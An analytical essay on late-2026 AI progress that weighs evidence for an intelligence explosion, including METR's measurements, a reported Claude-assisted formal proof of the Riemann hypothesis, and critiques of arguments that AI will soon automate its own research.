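Anthropic changed its position within weeks. A document for its stock-market launch in early November said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a later filing said it had. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic based this on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models. Because the definition covers expected progress, the company can meet the threshold by revising a forecast, even if its measurements stay the same. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, promised that Anthropic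 would publish its own analysis of the pace.

### Does the progress compound?

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of AI progress to keep rising, and METR has measured one increase. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and then gained 19 the next year. It would be hard to tell whether that was a one-time increase or the start of a continuing rise.

| | Points in the first half-year | Points in the whole year | Points in the following year |
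|---|---|---|---|
| The pace jumps to 19 and stays there | 9.5 | 19 | 19 |
| The pace climbs steadily from 10 to 28 and keeps climbing | 7.25 | 19 | 37 |

The two companies look the same at the end of the first year and differ by only about two points halfway through it. With a handful of new models a year and noisy scores, an observer could easily mistake one for the other during that year, but the difference would be unmistakable by the end of the next. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and listed them as a reason its estimate might be too low.

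Forecasters who assume the speed-up continues get alarming results. Rodriguez describes two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Each interval is half the last, so the series would fit into two years even if it continued forever, which is how hyperbolic growth behaves. Only the first interval is based on a measurement. Cotra extrapolates to superintelligence within a year, but she calls this extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on compounding.

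Tom Davidson of Forethought separates the two conclusions that people drew from METR's assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a strong update towards AI soon automating all of AI research, because AI is already better at it than he thought and is improving faster. He makes only a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion after that, which he still calls far from inevitable. His reasons follow the loop through its stages:

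1. *From a more capable model to more research labour.* A modest rise in test scores brought a large rise in the amount of useful work, so he now considers this stage much stronger than before.
2. *From more labour to more research overall.* Progress doubled without running into a shortage of computing power. This rules out the strictest views about such a bottleneck, but a shortage could still become serious later. Some algorithms may also appear only when training runs grow.
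3. *From more research to a more capable model.* Some of the recent speed-up came from easier progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, and not from extra effort. This is modest evidence that research pays off better than he had assumed.

Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress became faster has to raise their estimate of at least one stage. If the same research effort produced faster progress for some reason other than AI, the third stage must be stronger than they thought. That seems right, though a temporary gain, such as a new training method that everyone has now adopted, strengthens the stage only while it lasts. The acceleration can also stop, since a loop of strength 0.5 doubles the pace of progress and then accelerates no further.

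Several researchers changed their forecasts by more than Davidson did. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, thezvi reports. He said he had been seriously wrong and that METR's finding had moved him substantially towards expecting superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris now puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Salvaggio quotes Patel's forecast that AI will match the field's best human researchers in a couple of months.

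### What was proved in November

Two weeks after METR published its assessment, many people took a result in pure mathematics as a sign that AI could soon improve itself. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points on a single line. The positions of the zeros on that line describe how the prime numbers are distributed.

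Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, the two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent programs checked the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The verifiers worked on an inert copy so that no malicious code in the original could interfere.

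A checker can confirm that a proof is valid without showing that it proves the intended theorem. The verifiers therefore also confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. For the proof to be wrong, every checking program would need to have an unnoticed fault, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge says his method also proves a generalised version.

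The verification doesn't show why the hypothesis is true. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in December the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

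The certificate also doesn't record who contributed what, so we depend on Alpöge's account. He says he combined two different ideas in a simplified setting, one of them already new, and steered the work towards a similar setting for the full problem. He says Claude then went far beyond him, for example by suggesting the right length for a chain of constructions that the argument needed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who described the pair as "A very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse." Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends six weeks later.

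People also supplied Mathlib and more than a century of number theory for Claude to draw on. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but his account does not obviously serve its interests, since a proof produced without a person guiding Claude would be better publicity.

### A forecast off by nine years

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. The Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement. thezvi points out that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their entries up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Five weeks before the proof, the Fields medallist Terence Tao said the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050".

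A few people made better predictions. Matt Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt on an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that a proof would arrive by the end of 2026. In July 2026 a pseudonymous writer called Myk posted a scenario in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day the verifiers certified the real proof. The scenario also has a proof that P equals NP following in January and Gödel's theorem collapsing on 9 February. As Popper noted, even a prophecy can come true by accident, so one correct date doesn't make the rest of the calendar trustworthy.

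The large miss is another case, like the mathematics medals of 2025, in which forecasters underestimated AI on problems with checkable answers, and it is a good reason to move similar forecasts earlier. But the price of a bet that someone will settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50 in about a week, which thezvi calls an overreaction, although he thinks the old price was too low.

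The proof gives no direct evidence about whether improvement compounds. A model that improved at a constant pace would also eventually reach the level needed for this proof, and forecasters who had misjudged that level would be just as surprised.

### From a proof to AI research

Alexandr Wang of Meta drew a much larger conclusion, which the Hindustan Times and Exame (2026) report at length. His argument runs roughly as follows:

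1. The Riemann hypothesis demanded more intellectual power than anything else people have done, and AI research demands far less.
2. An AI system helped to prove it.
3. So a lack of raw intelligence is not what stops AI from doing AI research.
4. So AI will soon be able to automate all AI research and become superhuman at improving itself.

The first step depends on intellectual tasks having a single order of difficulty. People may roughly agree on which tasks are harder for them, but machines don't follow that order. Chess programs beat the world champion decades before any program could hold a decent conversation. Understanding AI makes the same point about the proof, which may come from a kind of intelligence that doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

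In the second step, Claude only "helped", because Alpöge, by his own account, chose the direction. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at choosing a direction and knowing when to give it up. Those agents ran on older models than the internal version of Claude that Alpöge used, so their failure doesn't prove that Wang is wrong. But the evaluations are the only direct test of Wang's conclusion so far, and their results count against it, so he would need a new test to support it.

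The fourth step doesn't follow even if we grant the third. Wang accepts that AI still lacks specialised knowledge, context and practical know-how in many fields, but treats these as tactical constraints that companies can remove. In AI research, one such constraint is the time and computing power experiments take. Claude could check a step in the proof by running Lean, but testing a new idea for training large models may take weeks and many chips.

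Wang's best evidence is a precedent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began to get full marks on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Since then, he says, AI has nearly solved programming and gained advanced skills in cybersecurity. Success with the Riemann hypothesis may likewise come before larger gains. The precedent deserves some weight, but it is a single case, and programming resembles competition mathematics in that a computer can check much of the work in both.

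Yudkowsky drew a narrower conclusion that is easier to defend. According to thezvi, he wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalise to making AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", and that improving AI belongs in that category. Part of that work clearly does, since a program can measure whether new training code runs faster or a new algorithm reduces a model's errors. Understanding AI notes that this sort of optimisation looks similar to the mathematics AI now excels at. But no one can test in advance whether a research programme is worth two years of a company's computing budget. AI could therefore automate the testable part of its own development quickly and still depend on people for the rest.

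Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He quotes a technical paper that says "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". A test score can serve as such a signal when AI writes faster code, but no model can yet produce equally good signals for every part of its own development. He compares a closed loop to a microphone in front of its own speaker. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to choose similar tasks and repeat one another's mistakes. A loop without variety or outside correction may therefore produce noise.

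His objection is strong against the idea that a model could soon improve itself without people, but weaker against recursive self-improvement in the broader sense, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. At Anthropic, the system that improves is the company, where researchers choose problems, chips run experiments and models do a growing share of the work. The loop can become stronger while people remain part of it, though they may limit its speed.

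Anthropic could measure how much the loop depends on people. It could give some projects to agents alone for a month and similar projects to agents working with researchers. Judges who didn't know which was which could then compare the results. If the agents did nearly as well on their own, and improved with each new model, that would be much stronger evidence for Wang's conclusion than any proof in mathematics.
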